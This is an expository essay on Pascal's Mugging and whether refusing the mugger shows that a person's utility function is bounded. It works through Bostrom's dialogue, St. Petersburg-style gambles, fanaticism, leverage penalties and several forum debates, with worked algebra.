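# Pascal's Mugging and Bounded Utility: What a Refusal to Pay Shows

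## The mugging and the terms of the dispute

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger demands a small sum of money and backs the demand with a story that is almost certainly false. But the stakes in the story are so large that, even multiplied by the tiny probability that it is true, they far outweigh the money. The ordinary method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities therefore implies that you ought to pay, yet hardly anyone thinks you should. Philosophers, economists and forum writers disagree about why not. Much of their disagreement is about whether people refuse because there is a limit to how much any outcome can count in their choices.

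The name plays on Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice religious belief requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (October 2007) uses finite stakes instead. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our world, which he says is a computer simulation, to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

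The carets are Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the stacking, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall. With four arrows, 3^^^^3 is a chain of 3^^^3 threes joined by double arrows. This six-character expression stands for a number too large for anyone to write out in ordinary digits.

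That gap between the size of the number and the length of its name causes the problem. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, under which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose that the story of the simulation and the magic powers takes a million bits to specify. Its probability is then 2 to the power of minus a million, which has about 301,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. But a tower of threes four layers tall has about 3.6 trillion digits, and naming it adds very little to the program. Each added arrow lengthens the program by only a few bits, while the number of victims grows far more than those bits reduce the probability.

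Yudkowsky was worried about how an AI would respond to the mugger. A person would dismiss the threat, but an AI that calculated its probabilities in this way, with nothing in its code to make it do the same, would let a minute chance of 3^^^^3 deaths override everything else. He had no solution. He said that it didn't feel to him as if 3^^^^3 lives were really at stake, and that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

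One commenter under the post raised the natural objection that the far-fetched possibilities cancel out, since paying might be what triggers the killing. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the threat makes it at least slightly more likely that paying would save lives than that it would end them. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a slight difference in probability is enough to favour paying.

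### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and worked through the arithmetic. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of a wallet holding 10 livres by promising to come back the next day with ten times the money. Pascal declines, but he admits a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man keeps his promises, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly declines again, because he thinks the man is much less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

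The mugger then claims to have magical powers and to be able to deliver any finite amount of good. Pascal puts the chance of the powers at one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and the chance that the man both has them and will honour whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion. They agree that 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and call that 1 Util. The mugger's final offer is 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is therefore

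10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 Utils.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

Pascal loses because he makes two concessions. First, he tells the mugger, "My Utility function is unbounded", and adds that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000 and that he believes in neither risk aversion nor discounting the future. Second, and less obviously, he names a single probability for any promise the mugger might make, before he hears how large the promise will be. A moment earlier, when they were discussing the 20,000 livres, he had lowered the probability as the promise grew. Much of the later argument is about which of the two concessions he should have refused to make.

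### Two senses of "utility"

Pascal's sum is an expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, but it is hard to say what these numbers measure.

In the standard theory, utilities come from choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, some function u represents them. The person ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q exactly when Σp(m)u(m) ≥ Σq(m)u(m), where the sums run over the possible outcomes m. The axioms require that the ranking is complete and transitive, that a small enough change in probability never overturns a strict preference, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options leaves their order unchanged. The function is unique except for the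 choice of zero and unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing them cannot create or remove an upper limit, so we can meaningfully ask whether a person's utility has one even though the units are arbitrary.

A person might prefer $1 billion for sure to a coin toss for $2 billion or nothing. To assign utilities, we can set the utility of receiving nothing at 0 and that of $2 billion at 1, then raise the chance of winning the $2 billion until the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure $1 billion. If that happens at 95%, the first billion has a utility of 0.95 and the second adds only 0.05. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) traces two opposed views on whether this means the second billion would bring the person very little extra satisfaction. On the view that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, it does, because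 utility measures the satisfaction that money brings. Decision theorists who follow Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage hold that the utility function represents only the person's attitude to risk.

Alaoui and Penta answer that a person's utility for money, u(m), reflects both how much they value the money and their attitude to risk. They imagine an ideal second good as a yardstick and let f(m) be the value of a sum of money, in units of that good, when no risk is involved. Given the standard axioms, and provided that the amount of the yardstick good never affects how the person ranks gambles over money, they prove that u(m) = g(f(m)). Here g is either a straight line or the curve g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α, where α measures how much the person dislikes risk as such. The yardstick good is hypothetical, and finding a real good that behaves like it is a separate problem.

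When α is positive, g can never exceed 1/α. So a person could value every additional happy day exactly as much as the one before, without end, and still have a bounded utility function purely because they dislike risk. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) also allow that the value of outcomes may have no upper limit while their utility does. They warn that the "utility" in "utilitarianism" is a person's welfare, which is different from both. For the mugging, the relevant utility is the number that represents choices, and arguments about pleasure, value or welfare need a further step before they apply to it.

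### Bounded and unbounded

Let n be a number of happy days. Pascal's utility function in the dialogue, u(n) = n, is unbounded because, for any number, some n has a higher utility. The function u(n) = n/(n + k), with k a positive constant, is bounded. It equals 0 when n is 0, 0.5 when n is k, and 0.9 when n is 9k. It keeps rising as n grows but never reaches 1. Someone with this function therefore always prefers more happy days to fewer, but the more they have, the less risk they will take to get more.

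Suppose Pascal had this function, with k = 10,000, and expected 10,000 more happy days of life. Giving up one day would lower his utility by about 0.000025. The best conceivable prize, however many days it contains, would raise his utility from 0.5 to just under 1, and a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of that adds less than 0.00000000000000005 to his expected utility. The mugger's offer therefore falls short by a factor of about 500 billion. But a bound protects Pascal only if it is low enough for the probability in question. If k were 10²⁰, he would hand over the wallet again, on almost the original terms, because the curve is still nearly straight at 10¹⁸ days.

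A person's utility function may have an upper bound, a lower bound, or both. Bostrom's mugger tests the upper bound because he offers a benefit, while Yudkowsky's tests the lower bound because he threatens harm. Beckstead and Thomas doubt both bounds but find the lower one harder to believe in, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

Whether utility is bounded affects whether a threat is coherent. Michael Vassar had suggested counting any number of identical lives as one, which would weaken Yudkowsky's version because 3^^^^3 different human beings are not possible. Nick Tarleton proposed getting around this by having the mugger threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility, measured by the victim's own utility function. The forum user komponisto discussed this version in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010). The threat works only on a victim whose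 utility can go that low. If the utility function has a floor, a threat to go far below it is incoherent.

### The St. Petersburg game

An unbounded utility function need not give infinite utility to anything. Under u(n) = n every outcome has a finite utility; there is just no largest one. Infinity can still enter through a gamble, and the oldest example is a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats as standard, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8. The expected payout is

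½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past every finite number, although every prize is finite. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play. Yet three times in four the prize is $4 or less, and the chance of winning more than $1,000 is 1 in 512.

In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér replied that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from an enormous sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. If pleasure stops increasing at 2²⁴ dollars, a little under 17 million, the game is worth $25. Cramér also considered the assumption that the value of money grows as its square root, which makes his version of the game (with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on) worth about 2.9 coins.

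A utility function is bounded only if it has a ceiling. The square root flattens as it rises but eventually passes every number, and so does the logarithm, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. With either function, expected utility is infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. If heads on toss n pays 4ⁿ coins, the square root of the prize is 2ⁿ and the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Such prizes can be designed for any unbounded function, which is why the economist Kenneth Arrow held that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. The theorems on unbounded utility address whether the axioms of rational choice require this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry infers that utility is bounded from the premise that no object can have infinite utility, but this doesn't follow, because u(n) = n is finite for every number n and has no upper bound.

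### Fanaticism, and what is in dispute

The mugging requires only one long shot with a large enough prize, not an infinite sum. The general view behind it is called fanaticism. It holds that for any probability above zero and any certain good, some prize is large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain good. Beckstead and Thomas call a nearly identical condition "recklessness". Someone who applies fanaticism to years of happy life must prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of some sufficiently long finite life, with immediate death otherwise, to a guaranteed happy century.

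The case for bounded utility draws on three claims, and people on both sides often run them together.

One view is that refusing the mugger reveals a bound on your utility. If there is some probability at which no prize or threat, however large, would persuade you to hand over five dollars, then expected utility theory implies that your utility function is bounded above and below. A commenter on komponisto's post had worked out the algebra in a few lines by 2010. It is less clear whether an ordinary refusal implies such a general disposition. People who believe in bounded utility have tended to be more confident than their arguments justify, and some admit this. In *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (October 2025), the writer claims to have a bounded utility function but concedes that the grounds are suggestive intuitions and that a properly satisfying argument is missing.

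Another claim, essentially Cramér's, is that human feeling cannot grow without limit, so the value people place on outcomes must level off too. Experiments can test this psychological claim, but it is about pleasure, distress and concern, not choice. Someone may choose to save the thousandth life as readily as the first without feeling a thousand times as much.

The last claim is that unbounded utility commits a person to fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas give a short proof for anyone who maximises expected value. If value is unbounded, then for any guaranteed good worth v and any probability p above zero, some prize is worth more than v/p, so a chance p of that prize is worth more than v. To avoid this result, a person with unbounded utility must stop maximising expected value, for instance by ignoring very small probabilities. Even a fanatic can refuse the mugger, though, because fanaticism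 concerns prizes at a fixed probability, and the mugger's promises may lose credibility as fast as they grow.

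## What a refusal to pay shows about a utility function

In December 2010, in the thread under *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, the forum user jsteinhardt argued that utility is bounded if the probability stays fixed however large the promise. jsteinhardt asked readers to set aside utility functions and consider only what they would want. They were to suppose they had somehow calculated a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that the worst possible thing would happen unless they handed over $5, and to decide whether they would pay. The worst possible thing might include infinitely many people being tortured forever.

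If you wouldn't pay $5 to avoid a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of the worst possible thing, then that thing is at most about 10¹⁰⁰ times as bad for you as losing $5, so your utility has a lower bound.

### The charge of circularity and the repaired proof

komponisto, who had written the post, objected that this assumed what it was meant to prove. Another commenter gave the reason: if utility has no floor, there is no worst thing that could happen, because for every terrible outcome there is a more terrible one. jsteinhardt accepted that the proof had been sloppy and posted a new one, which never mentions a worst outcome. It has two premises. Nothing is so bad that you would pay $5 to remove a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of it, and nothing is so good that you would pay $5 to get a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of it. It follows that your utility is bounded below and above.

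The posted version is only a few lines long and has a slip in an exponent, so here is the full derivation. Let the status quo have utility 0 and the status quo minus $5 have utility −c. Let p be the fixed probability and X any outcome.

With a threat, keeping the money leaves you a chance p of X and otherwise the status quo, which has an expected utility of p·u(X). Paying gives you −c for certain. If you refuse, then p·u(X) ≥ −c, and so

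u(X) ≥ −c/p.

With an offer, keeping the money gives you 0. Paying gives you a chance p of X and otherwise the status quo minus $5, for an expected utility of p·u(X) − (1 − p)c. If you refuse, this is no more than 0, and so

u(X) ≤ (1 − p)c/p,

which is slightly less than c/p. Since X could have been anything, no outcome lies further than c/p from the status quo.

When p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this bound is very loose. If saving a stranger's life is worth two million times as much to you as $5, the ceiling is 5 × 10⁹³ lives, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). You could satisfy both premises and still care about each additional life as much as the one before, up to numbers that no actual decision will ever involve. If p were one in a million, the bound would be much tighter, because no outcome could be more than a million times as bad as losing $5. But far fewer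 people would accept the premises at those odds. Anyone who would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of their own death rejects the first premise. As p gets smaller, the premises become easier to believe, but the bound rises in inverse proportion to p.

The proof also requires both premises. Another commenter, wedrifid, had noticed that the first version established only a floor on utility, and illustrated this with "Pascal's Samaritan". Suppose someone's utility has a floor but no ceiling, and an extra $5 would raise their chance of some wonderful outcome Y by 1/3^^^3. The Samaritan offers them $5 in return for a 90% chance of sending the universe to hell. This person would ignore Yudkowsky's threat but accept the Samaritan's offer if Y is good enough, because the floor limits how bad hell can be. wedrifid gave Y infinite utility, but a large enough finite utility also works.

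komponisto was not satisfied with the repaired proof either, and asked again why anyone should assume the premises. The complaint is partly right. For someone who maximises expected utility, there is a probability at which both premises hold exactly when their utility is bounded, so the proof moves between two descriptions of the same thing. That can still be useful, since most people have a clearer opinion about handing over $5 than about whether a function has a ceiling. But it will only persuade someone who finds the refusals more obvious than they find unbounded utility plausible.

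jsteinhardt gave two reasons for accepting the premises. One was that things with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ "don't actually happen". wedrifid doubted this, and as a general claim it is false. Shuffle together two packs of cards with different backs, and the order that results had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁶. (Nobody had named that order in advance, of course, which may be what jsteinhardt had in mind.) The other reason was that whoever rejects the premises will have to pay up in some case of this kind.

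komponisto was willing to. jsteinhardt described an outcome with a utility of 10⁷⁵⁰ and a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and supposed that an argument or some event then raised the probability to 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. At that point $5 would buy an expected utility of 10²⁵⁰, which komponisto called "a pretty good deal". Raising a probability by a factor of 10⁵⁰⁰ takes an enormous amount of evidence, komponisto pointed out, as much as it would take to get from 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ to even odds. What they really disagreed about was whether any outcome could be worth 10⁷⁵⁰. komponisto was undecided, and thought that jsteinhardt had offered little beyond being unable to imagine one. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* describes a similar attitude among people who are neutral about risk. They multiply their best estimates of probability and utility and pay if the product is large enough, on the view that "There are no Pascal's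 muggings, only bad bets."

### Why avoiding fanaticism means having a ceiling

The upper half of the 2010 proof is a special case of a result that doesn't depend on the $5 or on any particular probability. Someone who maximises expected utility avoids fanaticism exactly when their utility function is bounded above. To prove this, we set the utility of the baseline at 0 and assume that at least one outcome is better than the baseline. As in the definition that Beckstead and Thomas use, someone with a chance p of a prize gets the baseline if they don't win the prize.

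If utility has no upper bound, the short proof from Beckstead and Thomas applies, and the person is committed to fanaticism.

Now suppose utility has an upper bound, and let M be the lowest such bound. Choose any probability p below 1. Because pM is less than M, some good x has a utility greater than pM. But a chance p of any prize y has an expected utility of p·u(y), which is at most pM and therefore less than u(x). No prize is large enough to make the gamble better than x, so fanaticism is false. The same reasoning with the signs reversed links a lower bound to the corresponding claim about harms.

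The second half of the proof works for any probability short of certainty, not just tiny ones. The bounded function in the earlier example was u(n) = n/(n + 10,000) for n happy days, with no days as the baseline. A guaranteed 10,001 days has a utility of just over 0.5, so someone with this function prefers it to a coin toss between no days and any number of days, however large. If they are guaranteed more than 9,990,000 days (about 27,000 years), they will refuse even a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything, whatever the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of attitude timidity, and some of the main objections to bounded utility stem from it.

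The probability below which you refuse every prize also depends on the price. No prize can compensate for giving up a certain good x at any probability up to u(x)/M, so the less you are asked to give up, the longer the odds you will accept. If a cent is worth a five-hundredth of $5 to you, that threshold is 500 times lower for a cent than for $5. A bound on utility therefore doesn't create a single probability below which you ignore every outcome.

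None of this determines which kind of utility function anybody has. As a commenter pointed out under *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?*, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't either, because in its basic form it allows both bounded and unbounded utility functions.

### A test with four outcomes

A later exchange produced a direct test for whether a utility function is bounded. In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong (2015) considered judging policies by their median utility, the level that the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, rather than their average utility. One attraction was that someone who maximises the median turns down Pascal's muggings. A commenter, AlexMennen, replied that this was no reason to give up the average, because someone with bounded utility can turn them down too. Armstrong didn't object to bounding a utility function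 to keep muggers away, but he treated it as a change made to a previously unbounded function. AlexMennen thought this was backwards and proposed the test to show why.

Find two outcomes, A and B, with A worse than B. Then pick an absurdly tiny probability p, and look for an outcome C so terrible and an outcome D so wonderful that you would rather have

- A, with a chance p of D instead, than
- B, with a chance p of C instead.

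Your utility is unbounded if you can find such a C and D for every p, and bounded if for some p you can't, even among extremely good and bad options.

The algebra is short. You prefer the gamble on A when p·u(D) + (1 − p)·u(A) is greater than p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(B), which rearranges to

u(D) − u(C) > ((1 − p)/p) × (u(B) − u(A)).

With p = 10⁻⁶, the multiplier (1 − p)/p is 999,999, so D must be better than C by more than 999,999 times the amount by which B is better than A.

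Let A be 10,000 happy days and B be 10,001. For someone with the unbounded utility function u(n) = n, A and B differ by 1, so the choice reverses only if D's utility exceeds C's by more than 999,999. It does if C is no days and D is a million days. If p is smaller, a long enough D will still reverse the choice.

For someone with u(n) = n/(n + 10,000), the difference in utility between A and B is about 0.000025. To reverse the choice, C and D would have to differ by 999,999 times as much, or about 25. That is impossible because this function stays between 0 and 1, so the test detects the bound. With p = 10⁻⁴, the test would miss the bound, because C and D would have to differ by only about 0.25, and the utilities of 0 and 10,000 days differ by 0.5. For this A and B, the test detects the bound only if p is below about one in 40,000.

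AlexMennen concluded that nobody bounds their utility in order to avoid paying the mugger. Your preferences "were simply bounded all along", and your refusal to pay proves it.

The test is sound for anyone who maximises expected utility, but that does not settle whether your response to a mugger passes or fails it.

### From one refusal to every refusal

Someone who refuses to pay an actual mugger turns down one promise, at whatever probability they give it. If you assign probability q to the mugger's delivering Y, your refusal shows only that the product q × u(Y) is no more than roughly the utility of the money, which doesn't limit q or u(Y) individually.

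Someone with unbounded utility can refuse every mugger if he thinks larger promises are proportionately less likely to be kept. Suppose Pascal values n happy days at n, without limit, and thinks the mugger has a 1/(2n) chance of delivering them. Every promise is then worth half a day to him, however large it is, so he refuses if his wallet is worth a whole day. komponisto made much the same point to jsteinhardt, saying that some things may be so bad that it would be worth $5 to keep their probability from reaching 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that a mugger's word doesn't raise it that far. Whether probabilities really fall this quickly is a separate dispute.

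Refusals imply a bounded utility function only if the person would refuse every possible prize at one fixed probability, and no amount of observing their choices could establish that they would. Any finite record of choices involves a finite number of outcomes, so one of them is the best. If a bounded function fits the record, an unbounded function that agrees with it on those outcomes and keeps rising beyond the best one fits equally well. Likewise, if an unbounded function fits, we can level it off above the highest stakes anyone has been offered and it will still fit.

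In practice, then, the evidence for the premise is what people report about themselves when they try to imagine all possible prizes at once. These reports are some evidence, but people aren't always sure why they would refuse. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered three possible reasons for his own reluctance, none of which concerns how bad an outcome can be. He wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make, disliked any plan that would most likely end in a loss, or ignored very small probabilities.

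It is also hard to hold such a small probability in mind. In another part of the 2010 thread, Scott Alexander and a commenter named David_Gerard argued about whether it had been reasonable to worry that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would destroy the world. David_Gerard put the chance at no more than 1 in 3 × 10²², because cosmic rays had already caused that many comparable collisions with the Earth. Alexander replied that nobody should be so confident that such an argument contains no mistake. He accepted far smaller probabilities in other cases, such as the chance that a truly random draw from all the atoms in the universe would pick one particular atom in his fingertip.

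jsteinhardt's question is more like the collider than the random draw. If you had "somehow calculated" a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of eternal torture, your first thought would probably be that there was something wrong with the calculation. Your answer may reflect that suspicion and reveal nothing about how you would treat a real chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A random draw could supply the right odds, but you would still have to believe that the person running it could deliver the prize.

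### Whether the refuser maximises expected utility

If someone maximises expected utility and would refuse every prize at a fixed probability, their utility is bounded. Armstrong's median rule shows that this inference can fail for someone who doesn't maximise expected utility. In a single decision, a one-in-a-million chance doesn't change the median unless the other possible outcomes are very finely balanced. A person who maximises the median of u(n) = n will therefore refuse every mugger at those odds. In the example with 10,000 and 10,001 days, no C and D will reverse their choice. By AlexMennen's test their utility is bounded, even though the function whose median they maximise is unbounded.

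Someone who follows the median rule fails AlexMennen's test for a rational agent because they violate the independence axiom, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both options shouldn't change which one you prefer. AlexMennen's example of a violation is a diner who picks ice cream over cake, then switches to cake on hearing that there is a 50% chance the kitchen has run out of both. The median rule can also give terrible advice. If you had no other decision ever to make, the rule would have you press a button that kills you with a probability of 49% and otherwise pays $5.

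This rule shows that refusing to pay does not imply a bounded utility function, though hardly anyone would propose it as a description of how people choose. People may well follow other rules that could lead them to refuse even if their utility were unbounded, such as ignoring very small probabilities.

One of jsteinhardt's explanations for refusing was an unwillingness to take events of extremely low probability seriously at all. That fits a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities better than it fits bounded utility. Someone with bounded utility still weighs such events in proportion to their probability. If the best possible outcome is worth M more than the status quo, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of it is worth 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × M, which is very little but more than nothing, so they would give up something worth less to get it. A person who wouldn't give up anything, however trivial, for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of any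 prize isn't maximising expected utility, unless they think that nothing could be better than the status quo.

Armstrong went further, telling AlexMennen that human beings don't have utility functions. We would have to construct them out of a mess of preferences, and he expected the result to depend on facts about the world. An anonymous commenter in the 2010 thread similarly worried that people's preferences change from minute to minute and that what they say they want often differs from what they choose. The commenter therefore thought it would be better to ask which utility functions come close to a given person's preferences.

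Refusing the mugger is one piece of evidence among others about a person's utility function. A bounded function fits the refusals, but an unbounded one may better fit the judgement that each additional life matters as much as the last. Someone who accepts that judgement and also thinks it right to refuse has to decide which view is mistaken, and they can't settle that from the refusal alone.

jsteinhardt and wedrifid disagreed about exactly this. To wedrifid, a utility function represents what you value, so if it favours paying the mugger you should be delighted to pay. "Utility functions determine our decisions, not the reverse!" jsteinhardt answered that the function is only a mathematical object that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees for anyone with consistent preferences. If an unintuitive theorem is leading you to do things that you don't want to do, something has gone wrong.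 On jsteinhardt's view your refusal is evidence about your utility function, whereas on wedrifid's it could be an error that your utility function would correct.

jsteinhardt and wedrifid ended up fairly close together. jsteinhardt conceded that an unbounded utility function is not inherently wrong and maintained only that it can't reflect what a human wants. wedrifid thought their own utility was quite likely bounded, though not because a bound would avoid the mugging.

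### Freeman's St. Petersburg Mugging

In 2011 Tim Freeman tried Pascal's Mugging on his readers. He said he had always wondered whether it had ever produced a payment, so he made his own offer and promised to keep a public record of the money he received. He argued that anyone who maximised an unbounded utility function should send him everything they had.

He combined the mugging with the St. Petersburg game. In the offer, Freeman is a god who tosses a coin for each dollar he receives. If there are N tails before the first head, he changes the universe so that its utility for the sender is at least 2ᴺ times some fixed amount D. The probability of exactly N tails followed by a head is (1/2)ᴺ⁺¹, so each value of N contributes at least

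(1/2)ᴺ⁺¹ × 2ᴺ × D = D/2

to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many values of N. Freeman stated openly that the offer was false. But he might be lying about that, and unless you were born certain that he isn't a god, you have to give some positive probability to his being one. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite expected utility is infinite, so you should send a dollar. The same goes for the next dollar, and the one after that.

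Senders were to pay through PayPal and label the transfer "St. Petersburg Mugging". Freeman promised not to spend the money on anything the senders would find especially valuable. By 7 June 2011, nobody had sent him any. One reader reported that his girlfriend had agreed to give a dollar she would otherwise have spent on soda, but that he had locked himself out of his PayPal account.

This is very weak evidence that people's utility is bounded. Freeman listed two other reasons why readers might keep their money: they might not be maximising expected utility, even on reflection, or they might have found a flaw in the argument. Commenters quickly found flaws. If you keep your dollar today, there is still some chance you will send it tomorrow, so keeping it also has infinite expected utility, and the calculation no longer favours either choice. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raises a related problem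 for Pascal's Wager: for every action there is a logically possible god who rewards it infinitely, so every action comes out equally good. Another reply was that someone pursuing an enormous payoff could find a more promising use for a dollar than sending it to Freeman.

Freeman also didn't record how many people had considered the offer or why they declined, and he made no parallel offer with an equally unlikely but modest prize for comparison. A reader with unbounded utility who thought there were better long shots would have declined, just as a reader with bounded utility would.

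## Other explanations of the refusal, and the cases that separate them

Freeman's readers may have kept their dollars for reasons that don't involve a ceiling on utility. They may have thought that a promise becomes less likely to be kept as fast as it becomes bigger, or that sending the dollar was as likely to do enormous harm as enormous good. They may not have wanted to become easy targets for anyone who made a similar promise. Or they may ignore very small chances. Each of these reasons, like a bounded utility function, leads to a refusal in the original mugging, so we have to change the story to find out which explanation is correct.

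### Larger promises, smaller probabilities

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gave the same probability to every promise the mugger could make. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thought Bostrom's figures were too small to cause real trouble, since he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. Even an offer to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) is manageable. If the full story of the stranger and his home universe takes more than 332 bits to specify, a prior that halves with each bit gives it a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The trouble starts with numbers like a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol). The story would need a description about a googol bits long to have a probability of one in a googolplex, and it plainly isn't that complicated.

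The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubt in a comment under *Pascal's Mugging* in October 2007. Suppose the fate of N people depends on one person's decision. Hardly any people in such a world can be the one who decides, so your chance of being that person, before you consider evidence about who you are, is about 1/N. This reduction in probability, called the leverage penalty, exactly offsets the size of the stake, because a 1/N chance of saving N lives is worth one life whatever N is. So a stranger who promises 3^^^4 lives has not made a better offer than one who promises 3^^^3, unless he also has more evidence.

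Saving one life for five dollars would still be a bargain, though, and each of the infinitely many promises the mugger could make would add about one life to the sum. Yudkowsky therefore kept the complexity penalty as well, so that a promise that takes K bits to describe contributes about 2⁻ᴷ of a life and the total is finite. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a similar rule, a prior that falls in proportion to the payoff, to limit what an agent can lose.

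The penalty depends on the number of people affected, but Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. To cover that case, we would have to count moments of life instead, so that only one of Pascal's 10¹⁸ days is the day of the decision. Yudkowsky thought the argument could be made about events in a causal network instead of people, which would allow this change.

komponisto reached a similar conclusion without counting anybody. In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, the utility function applies to low-level descriptions of the world, which don't mention the mugger's words. "3^^^^3 units of disutility" is a short phrase, but human values are complicated, so a world that really was that bad might take a very long description. On this view the threat only looks simple, and talking about it does almost nothing to make it probable. The weak point is copying. A program that runs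 one miserable life 3^^^^3 times is barely longer than a program that runs it once. komponisto's prior therefore needs something like Vassar's suggestion that identical lives count only once, and that is a claim about what we value, not about what is likely.

Yudkowsky himself objects that the leverage penalty can withstand almost any evidence. Suppose you refuse to pay for a googolplex lives because you put your chance of having so much influence at one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes full of galaxies, and a gap opens in the sky to show him at a console with a green button. You still refuse, because you would need about a googol bits of evidence to change your mind, and no human being can take in that many. By Yudkowsky's generous estimate, a century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one,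 far less than a googolplex to one. He calls someone who reasons like this a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. You would also have to reject simple equations that fit the telescope data on dark energy perfectly if they implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people.

At the scale of the visible universe, ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty. If 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life depend on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes supply about a megabit of information per second.

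Someone who accepts the penalty can still count the hole in the sky as evidence. If the sight is a billion times more likely when the mugger is truthful, the probability that he is truthful rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10⁹/3^^^3. Multiplying that by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars, so they pay, while remaining practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever. He said he would instead admit that his prior had been wrong if the sky actually opened, but not if the mugger merely asked him to imagine it. He conceded that this was logically incoherent, but defended it because his computing power is limited.

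AlexMennen, who had proposed the four-outcome test, criticised this defence in 2017. If you think there is a 10⁻¹² chance of seeing such a sky, and that you would then give the mugger's claim a chance of one in a thousand, you must give the claim a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ now. He also argued that people's actual beliefs don't reflect the penalty. Suppose that after opening the sky the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth about the lives, some unlikely proposition X is also true. Most of us would then consider betting on X at good enough odds, but someone who still gave the mugger a chance of 10⁹/3^^^3 would be no more willing to bet than before.

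That is good evidence about what people would believe after seeing the sky open. It also shows what a coherent person would have to believe beforehand, but the people who refuse to pay may not be coherent.

A simpler version of the same approach is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising way to justify refusing to pay, but concedes that some long shots can still be worth taking under a prior that penalises large stakes.

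### Cancellation and exploitation

As a commenter under Yudkowsky's original post pointed out, the mugger might kill all those people because you paid. The two possibilities cancel out only if they balance almost perfectly. Suppose there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that paying saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and the chance that it kills as many people is smaller by just one part in 10³⁰. Paying still saves 10⁵⁰ lives on average. Yudkowsky adds that if the two chances were exactly equal before the mugger spoke, hearing him say "save" would upset the balance, because he isn't exactly as likely to say it if he means to kill as if he means to save.

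Cancellation is more convincing for the ordinary effects of our actions that we can't foresee. Helping someone across the road might cause a hurricane decades later, but it might equally prevent one. A minute difference between the two chances doesn't matter, because a hurricane does only so much damage. If there is no limit to the damage, any difference can matter, so approximate cancellation is enough for someone with bounded utility but not for someone with unbounded utility.

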